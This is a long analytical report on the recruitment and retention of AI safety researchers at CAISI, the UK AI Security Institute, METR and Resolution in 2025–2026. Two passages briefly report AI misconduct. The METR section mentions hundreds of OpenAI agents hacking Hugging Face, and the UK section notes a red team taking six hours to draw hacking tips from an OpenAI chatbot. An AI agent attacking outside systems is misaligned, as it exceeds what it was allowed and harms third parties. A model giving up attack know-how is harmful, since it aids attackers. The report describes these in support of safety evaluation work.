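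In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In a press release listed on its *AI Safety Institute* page, the Commerce Department described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST was still recruiting in December 2025, when it presented CAISI as a "startup within government" and sought software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cybersecurity experts. Much of the testing was the same kind of work as before, but the public purpose offered to recruits was now the national interest rather than safety, a change that someone who had joined in 2024 to prevent harm from AI had not agreed to.

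CAISI's freedom to publish shrank in 2026. In May the Commerce Department removed details from its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told it to stop, according to Gizmodo, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

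The objections came from both parties. In a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's public comparisons of American and Chinese models and asked them to let the center publish as far as possible (Budd, 2026). He also noted that an executive order of June 2 had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks. So part of the work that might attract a researcher to CAISI was going to other agencies.

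The halt was partial. In July CAISI and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves people's performance. But assessing new models is the work most likely to build a researcher's reputation, so restricting it weakens one of the main attractions of leaving a company for government.

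According to CAISI's careers page, none of its six teams was hiring by September 30, 2026. Low pay does not easily explain this, because it would leave open positions that nobody would take. The center may have spent its budget, or its managers may have been waiting for a permanent director. In either case, higher salaries would not have brought anyone in that month.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

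In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. He had worked at OpenAI and then, since December 2024, at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk explains, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

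Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, and one source said some senior White House figures had not known in advance about his selection.

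The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

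These accounts can be partly reconciled. Burns may well have started work without completing the formalities, since a new director can still be going through onboarding after four days. The accounts still differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's version is more likely because the department gave no reason and the Post's explanation fits the state of relations with Anthropic at the time, although it relies on anonymous sources. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific justification (Khanna, 2026).

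Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who helped shape its early AI policy, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". In June, Ball took a job at OpenAI, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported.

Burns's case is a very good example of the political risk of accepting a government job. The government backed out within a week, after he had taken steps he could not reverse. Other researchers at Anthropic who were considering CAISI could reasonably conclude that their employer's disputes would count against them, however good their work. The case is a poor example of government pay keeping experts away, because Burns accepted the job.

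Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned on July 20, after three months, and Quartz (2026) noted that officials gave no reason. Axios' *Scoop* reported a Commerce official's claim that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's statement in April had simply called Fall the "next Director". Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House ousted Fall as well, while the department calls his departure a resignation. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. Since Fall had no tie to Anthropic, hostility to that company cannot explain all of the center's instability.

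### Who runs CAISI now, and what Congress has offered

Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June 30 and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, has also been CAISI's acting director since Fall left. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. On November 8 ABC News reported that the center still lacked one and that others had left.

The White House has meanwhile taken closer control. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials there, to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. If so, Kratsios shared responsibility for CAISI during the months when it lost Fall and stopped publishing model assessments, which he did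 not address in his remarks about resources.

Some critics told ABC News they feared the administration might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The move could appeal to recruits who want direct access to decision-makers, but it would put off those who left a company to be more independent.

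Congress has so far concentrated on the center's legal status and budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law. The bill, H.R. 9363, was written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte believes the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

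At the cost per post estimated above, $20 million would pay for about 94 people and $100 million for about 470, which would allow CAISI to hire again. But neither the bill, as FedScoop describes it, nor the changes to the center's name and reporting lines in autumn 2026 raise the salaries it can offer or give it new hiring powers. In November its allocation was still $10 million a year.

A law establishing CAISI would address part of the political objection, since no administration could then abolish the center without Congress. The America First Policy Institute wants such a law to protect the center's mission from political turnover. The law would not necessarily stop a White House from replacing the director after four days or keeping test results private.

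### What the Anthropic share listing could change

The main reply to the argument about pay is that people who are already rich can afford to take a government salary. This reply became more important on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. An employee with many millions in shares may no longer care much about the difference between a federal salary and a company package.

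The effect depends on how many of those shares have vested. If two employees each hold a four-year grant now worth $4 million, the one who joined in January 2023 would forfeit less than $200,000 in shares by leaving, because nearly all of the grant has vested. The one who joined in November 2025 would forfeit $3 million. The listing therefore makes leaving easiest for the experienced people whom governments find hardest to recruit, unless the company has since given them new grants. It gives recent recruits a stronger reason to stay until their shares vest.

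The federal divestment rules add a further cost, because a recruit who has to sell shares gives up any later rise in their price. While Anthropic was private, its employees could not sell their shares on an exchange. The listing removes that difficulty, although companies commonly stop staff from selling for up to six months afterwards. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets federal employees postpone capital gains tax on shares they must sell to avoid a conflict of interest, if they reinvest in approved assets such as diversified funds. The provision excludes the "special government employees" who would make up a reserve corps, so a wealthy researcher could find a full-time post easier to accept than an occasional one.

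Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, told Axios that he resigned over AI safety two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, September 2026). His decision shows that a strong enough belief about AI risk can outweigh unvested shares, even at a company whose value is rising fast. But he was leaving in protest, not accepting a lower-paid public job, and his case is weak evidence of how most of his colleagues would choose.

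Any wave of departures may become visible only in 2027, when more staff can sell, and it would not necessarily benefit the government. Researchers who no longer need a salary can join a nonprofit, start one or stop working, all without a drug test or a trial period. Everyone this listing makes rich has also worked at Anthropic, and according to the Post, Burns lost his job because of that background.

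### The questions that divide the two sides

One disagreement is about how many suitable people would come. CAISI's budget covers a few dozen posts, so it does not need a large share of the field. The 35,000 expressions of interest in the Tech Force are weak evidence of whether CAISI could fill those posts well. The useful figure would be the number of people with frontier experience who accept an offer. Irving thinks many company researchers should move, but Kratsios expects recruitment to stay difficult without more money.

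People also disagree about how long a recruit has to stay for the hire to count as a success. Two years is enough for a tour of duty but short for a research programme that takes several years to produce results. Slow hiring is also a bigger problem for short appointments. If a clearance takes a year, the government may wait one year for two years of work.

It is harder to tell whether mission or working conditions attract those who do join. The Federation of American Scientists stresses freedom to choose and publish research, while Kratsios appeals to service with the phrase "tours of duty". An employer that kept its public purpose but lost its freedom to publish would help separate the effects of mission and working conditions. CAISI came close to being such a case in 2026, but it also lost two directors and stopped hiring, so nobody can isolate the effect of the publication rules.

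The last dispute is whether one institution can repeat another's success. Britain and the United States offer top researchers similar salaries, and both have special powers to hire them. If those terms were enough, CAISI should have been able to build a comparable staff. If the British institute's success depended more on its larger budget, steady political support or founders, another employer could copy its pay scale and job advertisements and still fail to attract the same researchers.

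## How the UK institute recruited, whom it attracted and whom it kept

The British and American institutes offered top researchers similar salaries. But by September 2026 the UK institute had become one of the world's largest government bodies for testing AI, while none of the teams at CAISI, the American institute, was hiring. The British government had given its institute far more money and steadier support than CAISI received, along with a special legal route for hiring. The UK institute had also attracted well-known researchers from leading companies before it had any results to show them.

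### From 14 researchers to more than 100

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had 14 AI researchers, all of them in the Frontier AI Taskforce that later became the institute, according to parliamentary records on the website Parallel Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted the taskforce to build a research team inside government, and TIME reports that officials modelled it on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit.

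The team grew at least sevenfold in under three years. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called it "impressive and growing" and wanted the next government to keep helping the institute recruit, Research Professional News reported. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's description of itself.

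The size of the whole organisation is less clear. AISI's advertisement for a director gives a total of approximately 200 staff, including those in policy and operations. Another advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives around 250. It uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, so it probably dates from before February 2025. Either the institute has shrunk since then or the two totals were calculated differently, perhaps because one includes staff on loan. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is probably the technical staff alone.

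The budget leaves plenty of room for salaries. Even if 100 technical staff all earned the top rate of £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million, a quarter of the annual total. The maximum the institute may pay one person therefore limits its offers to senior researchers much more than its budget does. CAISI had the opposite problem in 2026, since a few dozen technical salaries would have used up its entire allocation.

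The institute kept its main work through political changes that could easily have disrupted this growth. Sunak, who created it, lost the July 2024 general election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer during 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* mentions that the government has also scrapped the institute's original department. In January 2025 TIME suggested that stability might be the institute's unique selling point, because researchers there could avoid both the industry's conflicts of interest and the uncertainty in Washington. The mass firings that threatened the American institute's staff began the following month.

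Someone giving up shares that vest over four years has good reason to care whether the new employer's funding will last as long. The institute advertises "long-term resourcing commitments" but gives no end date. If the £360 million that The New York Times reported includes the institute's first £100 million, the rest would last nearly four years at the current rate of spending.

### An exception to open competition

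British law normally requires the civil service to fill its posts on merit, through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, that the people it wanted were used to faster hiring. They expected to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes them as some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields.

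The Commission and the institute avoided the problem by using section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The department first had to make a business case, in which it argued that the institute had an urgent strategic goal and needed to set up its team quickly, and that the rest of government did not have people with the necessary AI skills.

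The Commission then piloted "class approvals". It approved a type of role and a way of recruiting for it, and the institute could appoint a small number of people within those limits. Presumably this spared the institute from making a separate case for every candidate. It still had to interview each candidate several times, on technical skill and behaviour. It reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that the institute was meeting the conditions. As the Commission gained confidence in the process, it expanded the pilot and allowed the department more exceptions. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

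Managers who can skip open competition may hire their friends. The interviews and reports are supposed to guard against this, as is the Commission's published list of every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. Those are senior grades, and many research posts probably fall below them, so outsiders cannot use the list to count the researchers the institute hired without open competition.

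The one-week figure describes what candidates expected, and there is no published figure for how long the institute takes. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, possibly including a take-home coding test, and then have two to four interviews. All of this would be hard to complete in a week, but the institute adapts the process to the role and the candidate, so it may move faster for someone with a competing offer.

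Some posts require security vetting, which can add to the wait. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from San Francisco could start in a post that doesn't require vetting but might have to wait years to do some of the national security work that Irving considered a special advantage of government.

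The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, including Americans, and sponsor their visas. CAISI accepts only US citizens, so its salary is irrelevant to anyone else who wants to do this work in government. The British institute therefore has a much larger pool to recruit from.

The exceptions are meant to bring in specialist skills "for a fixed period", but the Commission does not give a standard length. A fixed period suits people who want to work in government temporarily, but it makes it harder to judge how well the institute keeps its staff, because a researcher who leaves when an appointment ends has done what both sides agreed, even if the institute would have liked them to stay.

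The new procedure cannot explain the institute's first important hires. Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and Irving agreed to join that December, so both had decided before the institute approached the Commission. The exception probably helped more with hiring dozens of other people, once the institute had a few leaders they wanted to work with.

### Model access, computing power and political attention

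Unlike a company's own safety team, the institute has to negotiate for access to models. The quality of that access affects what its staff can find out and who wants to work there.

In 2023 Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their models, but the details took months to settle. Officials worried that companies could watch the government's tests and adjust a model to pass them. Under the compromise TIME describes, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can design advanced experiments with one could do the same with the other.

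By 2026 the arrangement gave staff access to some of the world's most sought-after models. Very few jobs outside the AI companies offer security researchers similar access. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

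However, the access is voluntary and has gaps. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. In the Lords debate, another speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. If that order covered the institute, most of its staff could have lost access to models they had already tested. After Burnham became prime minister, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

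The institute also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputing schemes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. It values their computing power at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares these facilities with others, and that figure is probably many times the value of what its own researchers use. Still, computing power is one of the main reasons safety researchers give for working at a company, so the offer removes an obstacle for projects that do not need a company's full training systems. Another attraction is that the institute can direct more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which lets a senior scientist influence more of the field than one team could cover.

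Of the conditions the institute offers, companies would find political attention the hardest to match. For a time Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a finding could reach Downing Street through one person. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Prime Minister Burnham about its research, and his office published the letter the next day. Speaking that day to the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

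He was relying on measurements by the institute's staff, who had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. A company researcher could have made the same measurements, but a prime minister would have been much less likely to use them in a plea for international action.

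The institute promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. Irving's experience supports the promise. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that about 80% of his technical advice was at first on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams and the rest was on alignment. He also found that government friction decreased over time, because people gave the institute more freedom once it had produced results. As chief scientist, though, Irving had more choice than a junior engineer would, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Someone whose career depends on publications would need to ask what a particular team can publish before accepting a job.

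### Who joined

Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving, who had led safety teams at two frontier companies, are the institute's best-known senior recruits from industry. Both joined when it had perhaps a few dozen researchers, had published no tests of unreleased models, and had very little to offer beyond its purpose and its connection to the prime minister. But they could help decide what the institute would become, which may have mattered as much to them as its public mission. Other new employers can offer the same chance, but only to their first few leaders.

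The institute also recruited senior academics. Chris Summerfield, its research director in June 2026, has led a team at the University of Oxford, and the machine learning professor Yarin Gal was also research director before leaving. Their decisions to join are weaker evidence that a public mission can make up for lower pay, because British universities generally pay less than the top of the institute's scale. An academic without a company offer may have given up little or no salary. Such recruits matter to the institute's work, but a public employer should not count them as researchers it won from industry.

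The same is true of staff from the intelligence agencies, whom The New York Times lists alongside academics and former company employees. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, came from another public employer, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. Nobody has published how the 100 or so technical staff divide among these backgrounds, so the number who turned down a frontier company could be far smaller than the total.

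The institute tells talented applicants on its careers page that they will own important problems early. This was true for Xander Davies, an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard University. At 25, Davies was leading the red team, which had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Few people of that age lead a team whose results go to both the companies and the government, so the job may have helped Davies's career more than a larger salary would have.

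Davies, an American, could also have applied to the American institute, CAISI. It had a much smaller budget and a much weaker political position, which may have deterred him, though he does not give that reason. The British institute's appeal to him suggests that public service in this field need not mean serving one's own country.

The New York Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their government work a "tour of duty". This is the best available evidence that the institute recruited against serious financial competition, but it is imprecise. The article does not specify how many people gave up such packages, whether they had written offers or already held company jobs, or how many years of pay the packages covered. A $2 million package spread over four years would be large but not extraordinary for the industry. The article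 also describes recruiting as a challenge for the institute.

Hogarth made a different kind of sacrifice when he sold his Anthropic shares. He told the newspaper that with a mortgage "it wasn't a trivial decision at all", but he still thought it was right. But he was an established technology investor, so his example is better evidence of how much conflict-of-interest rules can cost than of how an ordinary safety researcher would respond to a job offer.

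### Who stayed

Public announcements cover the institute's leaders much better than its researchers. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped create the institute and the Bletchley Park summit, was one of the first prominent people to leave. He left in August 2024 after two years in the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. He called the work "an honour and a privilege" and did not name his next employer. Rajkumar had been a policy adviser, so his departure is weak evidence of whether the institute can keep technical staff.

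Irving started work in April 2024 and announced in May 2026 that he would leave. He called the institute his favourite job to date and said he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit. He would continue to advise the institute. UKTN reported in 2024 that the institute would open a San Francisco office, but the current careers page lists only British locations. The institute might have kept him if it had had a permanent American base.

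Leung stepped back from both her full-time roles at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Irving had served for about two years and Leung for almost three. Neither gave pay as a reason for leaving or announced a move to a frontier company, and both kept a connection with the institute. These would be good results if they had joined for a limited period of public service, but they are much less satisfactory for an organisation that needs experienced people to lead research lasting longer than two or three years.

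Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and former government adviser who had helped to establish the institute, became director in August, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer. Neither came from a company's research team. The director shares control equally with a chief research officer, according to the institute's advertisement for the post. The August and September announcements did not name successors to Irving as chief scientist or Leung as chief technology officer.

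Irving had publicly invited experienced research directors to apply for his job, which fits his view that junior people are much easier to recruit. Leung's other job, as the prime minister's AI adviser, was also hard to fill quickly. Burnham was still looking for one on October 22, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The institute's careers page still offers recruits the chance to work with the prime minister's AI adviser.

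Morale may be a larger threat to the institute than pay. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. According to a Korean account of the article, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), four people familiar with the matter blamed intensive testing before model releases and the speed at which the technology was spreading and improving.

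The institute's mission probably contributes to this strain. It attracts people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and their work then shows them early what new models can do. The companies' release schedules set many of the deadlines, so staff may have only days to test a model that worries them. Higher salaries would not make the work less alarming, but more staff could spread the load. "Several" people is too vague to show whether stress is more common at the institute than at a frontier company or any other demanding workplace.

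People have also moved from British public roles into the companies. Matt Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit and an AI adviser to the prime minister. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister in a letter that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how the government would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information.

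Clifford's move illustrates that companies value experience in government, but it isn't evidence of what the institute's staff would choose, because he was neither a safety researcher nor an employee there. The value companies place on this experience lowers the financial cost of a tour of duty for someone who plans to return to industry, since a few years of lower pay may lead to a better job later. But if too many people take that route, the public may start to doubt the independence that attracted others to the institute.

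How many people the institute will need to recruit depends heavily on how long its staff stay. To keep 100 technical staff, it has to replace about 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, 33 if they stay for three, and 25 if they stay for four. Between autumn 2023 and June 2026 the technical team grew by a little over 30 people a year, net of departures. If two-year stays became normal, the institute would have to hire more than that each year just to keep the team at 100.

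### Hearing only from those who joined

Nearly all the public accounts of deciding whether to work at the institute come from people who took a job there. People who turned down an offer and stayed at a company have had little reason to write about it. Leung, Irving and Hogarth all describe joining as worthwhile. They may be right, but people who give up a lot of money for something tend to look for reasons to justify it, and Irving and Leung also had an interest in attracting applicants.

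The careers page has a smaller version of the same problem. It quotes praise for the institute from Irving and Gal, both listed as former employees. Their praise may be sincere, and Irving repeated his after deciding to leave, but an unhappy former employee would be unlikely to appear there. The Financial Times's anonymous sources correct this bias a little, although people who speak to a newspaper about stress are not representative either.

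Neither the institute nor the government appears to publish how many job offers the institute makes to researchers, what share accept, how many staff leave each year or where they go. Without the number of refusals, the size of the team doesn't show how well the institute competes with industry pay. Hiring 100 technical staff would take 125 offers if 80% of people accepted, but 500 if 20% did. Only the higher rate would mean that a public mission and good working conditions usually overcome the pay gap. Even an acceptance rate would leave out everyone who ignored a recruiter's message or never considered applying.

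The figures would be most useful if the institute separated them by career stage and by the alternative each person had. A high acceptance rate among academics would be unsurprising, but it would be remarkable if ten of twenty senior company researchers accepted their offers, and that would strengthen Irving's hope that many more could move. The institute could publish such totals without identifying anyone, perhaps by combining several years.

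The evidence shows that governments can hire some AI safety researchers. The institute has done so repeatedly, at several career stages, with a maximum salary far below what the companies pay. But it never needed to persuade most of the field. To hire ten people a year from the roughly 373 company safety staff in Olson's count, for example, it would need just under 3% of them to be willing to move each year.

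## What nonprofit alignment organisations show

Nonprofits recruit for much the same public purpose as government institutes, but they set their own salaries and hire without civil service rules. Comparing the two therefore helps to show how much of a government's difficulty in hiring comes from the terms it offers. Those terms do not seem to be the whole problem, because METR still cannot find enough people even though its top research salary is more than two and a half times the UK institute's.

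The higher pay also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When someone leaves a company for METR, the mission may have persuaded them, or they may have already wanted to move and the salary let them afford it.

### Leaving a company for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company, not only Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck. Someone who believes this has little reason to look for a more careful company and would more naturally move to a nonprofit or a government.

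Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). METR now lists him among its technical staff. Neither man could easily have joined CAISI instead, because it had no open posts that September.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, according to figures from the talent-data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). The other 40% went to nonprofits, governments, universities, startups and all other companies. These figures cover every kind of AI work, so safety researchers may behave differently.

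Far more employees of frontier AI companies worry about AI than resign over it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter warning that AI might already be advancing faster than people could control, 金融界 reported. METR lists 25 technical staff, so it could double that number by hiring fewer than 2% of the signatories. Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and many of the signatories probably lack the skills METR needs. Plenty of people seem to share METR's concerns, but too few of them also have the right experience and are willing to leave their jobs.

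### Why METR pays so much

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, and became independent in 2023 (The Star, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026). Its first large grant came in 2024, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, arranged about $17 million (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). At the midpoint of METR's 2026 pay range for research roles, that would pay 25 technical staff for about 20 months, with nothing left for other staff.

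METR has since added many other donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Governments that cannot match METR's salaries can therefore still pay for some of its researchers' work.

METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It also matches retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary, and it pays applicants for their test work and for a trial of about two days in the office. Keeping salaries competitive has required the steep pay rises since 2024 described earlier.

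METR evidently pays this much because its leaders think that its mission would not attract enough good people on nonprofit salaries. Some of its staff might well have come for less, as Benton's reasons for leaving Anthropic suggest. But an employer that sets pay high enough to attract reluctant recruits usually has to pay enthusiastic ones similar rates, or they will resent it.

Joining METR still means giving up equity, which in the earlier worked example was 27% of the company package for the new PhD and 48% for the senior researcher. At CAISI, the same two people would have given up 69% and 80% of the package. METR's record therefore shows that some researchers will sacrifice between about a quarter and a half of their pay for work they believe in. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would accept a federal salary.

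Barnes wrote in an undated post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR's recruiting depended partly on fundraising, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. In August 2026 she said that METR could raise the money it needed and that the supply of people was the real limit. METR may have found more donors between the two statements. The statements are also compatible, because when suitable people are very scarce, extra money mostly raises the price of hiring them.

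In the undated post, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual company employees, within limits. METR now refuses such donations, so it cannot take money from the people Anthropic's share listing has made rich.

### Irving's new organisation

Irving left the UK institute to start Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit where he is chief scientist. He explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a friend had just started a company called Sequent.

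Resolution aims to find good reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains one. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI to do much of the work. Three of its seven listed founders, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the UK institute. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. More researchers from both organisations have joined them.

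None of the seven came straight from a frontier company, although Irving had earlier worked at two. Resolution therefore first drew people from a government institute and a smaller nonprofit. Murfet had previously given up a tenured post in pure mathematics, a real sacrifice, but of job security more than of industry pay.

When Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, left for Resolution, several members of the institute's alignment team followed him. The team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund. Irving moved to California for family reasons, but these do not explain the others' decisions, especially as Resolution lets some researchers work from London. They may have wanted to keep working with him, preferred Resolution's research plan, or liked the pay. In any case, they could leave the government without giving up the mission. A government institute that hires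 a well-known scientist to attract a team can lose much of the team when that scientist leaves.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. The full sum is about 16 times CAISI's annual budget and nearly twice the UK institute's. The grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the faster federal routes routinely take three to six months to hire one person.

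Resolution says it will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the companies' equity. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Paying 60 people the senior researcher's company package of $976,000 would cost about $59 million a year, which would use up the base grant in under two years even if Resolution bought no computing power. At the midpoint of METR's research range, the same 60 salaries would cost about $24 million a year. Resolution has to rely on its mission and working conditions to make up the difference, and Coefficient Giving was unsure enough of the result that it made part of the grant depend on hiring.

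One of those working conditions is the research itself. The companies do little alignment theory, and Resolution argues that no large organisation has specialised in it. A mathematician who wants to do this work may see a company job as a poor substitute, even at twice the pay. Resolution also decided not to move its team into a company, because it might "need to yell" if it finds that alignment is very hard, and because company researchers tend to drift towards urgent problems with current models. The chance to do theory would not do much to attract an experimental researcher whose project depends on a company's largest models.

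### The shortage of experienced people

In an older recruitment post, METR wrote that its main bottleneck was finding people who had done substantial machine learning research. It was building tests of whether AI could automate such research, and designing a realistic test requires experience doing that work. People get this experience mostly at AI companies, which also pay the most to keep them.

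Resolution describes a similar shortage across the field, where donors now have more money than they can easily spend because too few experienced researchers are available to lead new organisations. It admits that it may make the shortage worse by competing for the same people. It plans to hire experienced researchers of varying seniority, but nobody early enough in their career to need substantial mentoring. It worries that this will reduce opportunities for younger people and has asked for ideas on how to avoid this.

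Like the UK institute, the nonprofits apparently find senior people the hardest to hire, even though they pay better and are not bound by civil service rules. A new public employer should therefore expect trouble filling senior posts even if it can avoid federal pay limits. It may do better with people Resolution turns away, provided it has someone to supervise them.

Demand for experienced outsiders is also about to grow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) quotes the promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and objects, among other things, that METR has too few staff for the task. If Anthropic keeps its word, METR's researchers will be able to study training methods that outsiders have rarely seen. That would weaken one of the best reasons for staying at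 a company, and it would also give METR more work than its 25 technical staff can do.

### Where new researchers go

MATS, a training programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni about their careers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers the first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control, either for an employer or independently.

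MATS found only three people among its alumni at the time who reported working to make AI more capable, and two of them answered too late to count in the sample of 72. Another respondent was a postdoc in a different subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

The low response rate makes the 78% figure very uncertain. The four rounds had about 157 alumni, and about 56 of them reported alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is likely to be below 78%, because people who had left the field were probably less interested in answering.

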